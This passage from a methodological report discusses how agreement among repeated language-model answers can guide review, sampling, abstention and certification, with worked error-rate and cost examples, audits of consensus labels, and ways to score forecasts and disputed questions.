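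Reviewers who did not know the labels then checked 90 of the 1,400 tasks and found two labelled wrongly. The sample included a larger share of the rarer labels, so Ding and Wu weighted the result and estimated about 12 errors in all 1,400. But the reviewers checked only 40 of the 1,134 tasks that the model had twice labelled as having no inconsistency. They found no errors in those 40, which puts an upper limit of 7.5% on the error rate for that group, or about 85 tasks.

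*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), which describes a benchmark built from historical documents, has a similar limit. Consensus settled about 12,600 of the benchmark's fields, and people checked 60 of these and found no errors. If those 60 were a simple random sample, the result would be consistent with an error rate of up to 5%, or about 630 fields.

An audit's results also apply only to material similar to what it sampled. In *VERDICT* (2026), which concerns programs that read drawings of chemical structures, a chemist checked labels from two tiers without knowing which tier each label came from. Labels in the "consensus" tier were 96% right on one collection of documents but about 72% right on another. A tester who changes the model, the subject or the rule for agreement therefore needs a new audit.

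Reading the errors can be as useful as counting them. The chemist found outputs the automatic filter had missed that repeated one fragment many times without describing a real molecule. The researchers found 20 such labels among 6,320, all in the consensus tier, and changed the filter to reject them.

### Four uses of agreement

Whether agreement is good enough may depend on the use. The figures in the table come from the example of 10,000 answers, except those for choosing the number of samples.

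| Use | What agreement has to do | Result | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering answers for review | Put more errors among the disagreed answers | 1,000 checks find about 325 errors instead of 86 | Good on most tests |
| Choosing how many samples to draw | Show when more samples are unlikely to change the majority | 60% fewer samples in Ding's simulation | Good, from limited tests |
| Abstaining | Remove enough errors to justify the right answers lost | Error rate falls from 8.6% to 6.0% | Mixed |
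| Certifying answers without review | Leave an acceptably low error rate in the agreed group | About 540 errors remain | Poor without an audit |

Using agreement to decide which answers to review first only requires that answers a model repeats be right more often than answers it changes. *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models* reports a favourable case. Three models graded gum disease from 105 case summaries in three sessions, and all four grading errors occurred where a model's answers split two to one. Four errors are too few to show that unanimous grades are reliable, but a reviewer who started with the split answers would have found all four.

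The benefit ends once reviewers have checked the disagreed group. In the example, correcting all 1,000 disagreed answers lowers the overall error rate to 5.4%. To reach 1%, reviewers would also have to check about 7,300 of the 9,000 agreed answers.

Agreement between samples can help decide how many to draw even if it does not predict correctness. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, drawing another 45 samples after the first five would not correct it. In Ding's simulation, the saving rose to 82% when GPT-4.1-mini reasoned before answering.

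If the system in the example declines to answer the 1,000 questions where its samples disagree, it avoids about 325 wrong answers but loses about 675 right ones. Abstaining is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding compared agreement with the model's stated confidence and with the probability the model gave to its own answer being true. None of the three was reliable enough on its own to decide when a model should abstain.

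Certification is the most demanding use, because nobody will check the accepted answers again. The tester should compare the tolerable error rate with the upper end of the interval, which is 8.3% for the agreed group in the example. That group would pass a 10% limit but fail a 5% limit. The tester can't determine the error rate among agreed answers from agreement alone, and it ranges from about 6% in Zhang and colleagues' data to 48% for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond. The tester should also publish the error rate among the certified answers, as Zhang and colleagues propose.

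Answers that two models agree on still need an audit. In *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 pro gave the same answer to 257 of 321 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Of these shared answers, 94.9% were right, which was not significantly better than DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on all the questions.

The audit can also show which answers are worth checking. Checking a group saves money if finding an error costs less than missing one. The cost of finding an error is the cost of a check divided by the group's error rate, so at $2 per check it is about $6 in the disagreed group and $33 in the agreed group. A company that loses $20 per missed error would save money by checking only the disagreed group, but one that loses $100 would save more by checking both.

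### Questions with no reference

Some questions have no reference answer at the time of the test. Nobody knows yet whether a forecast is right, and experts may disagree about the causes of a war or the best treatment for a disease. The tester can still sample answers and divide them into two groups, but can't measure either group's error rate.

Contradiction checks such as those of Paleka and colleagues can be run immediately, and an analyst can review the contradictory forecasts first. But a forecast can pass these checks and still be bad.

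For forecasts, the tester can record the model's probabilities and score them once the outcomes are known. Suppose a model forecasts whether each of 100 events will happen by the end of 2027, and 30 of them will, ten by the end of 2026. A tester who scores only the settled questions at the end of 2026 will score just the ten events that have happened, since the others could still happen. A model that gave every event a 90% chance would get an excellent Brier score of 0.01 on those ten, but its score on all 100 would be 0.57, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. The tester should therefore wait for the deadline before scoring any of the questions, even those already settled, though the developer may have replaced the model by then.

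The tester can also ask related questions that do have references. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, a post by an engineer, suggests first asking a simple question on the same topic, with web search off. If the model can't answer it, the user should not trust the model on that topic. Otherwise, the user turns search on and asks the harder question several times. The engineer tried this on four models with questions about eight sports leagues, such as how much total playing time there is in a season.

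Average accuracy closely followed the stability of the answers, partly because one answer that is far off lowers both when most of the others are right. The procedure also depends on the first step, because some models consistently guessed too high on the least-known leagues. The engineer calls the work exploratory. A right answer to an easy question is only weak evidence that the model's answer to a hard one is right.

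For disputed questions, a panel of experts can provide a provisional reference. The experts should answer separately before any discussion, so that one confident member does not sway the rest. If six of nine favour one explanation and three favour another, the tester should record the split instead of treating the majority view as fact. A grader can then check whether the model describes the disagreement fairly and gets the undisputed facts right. But experts with similar training can share a mistake, so a panel's agreement, like a model's, can be wrong. The result therefore measures agreement with those experts, which may differ from accuracy.

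If the disputed questions do have right answers, the tester can still put bounds on the model's error rate. Choi and colleagues do this by assuming first that all the unchecked answers are right, then that they are all wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions have no reference, and the model is wrong on 10% of the other 800. Its error rate on the whole set could be anywhere from 8% to 28%. A random sample can't narrow this range, because nobody can check the 200 answers, and the model may do much better or worse on disputed questions than on settled ones.
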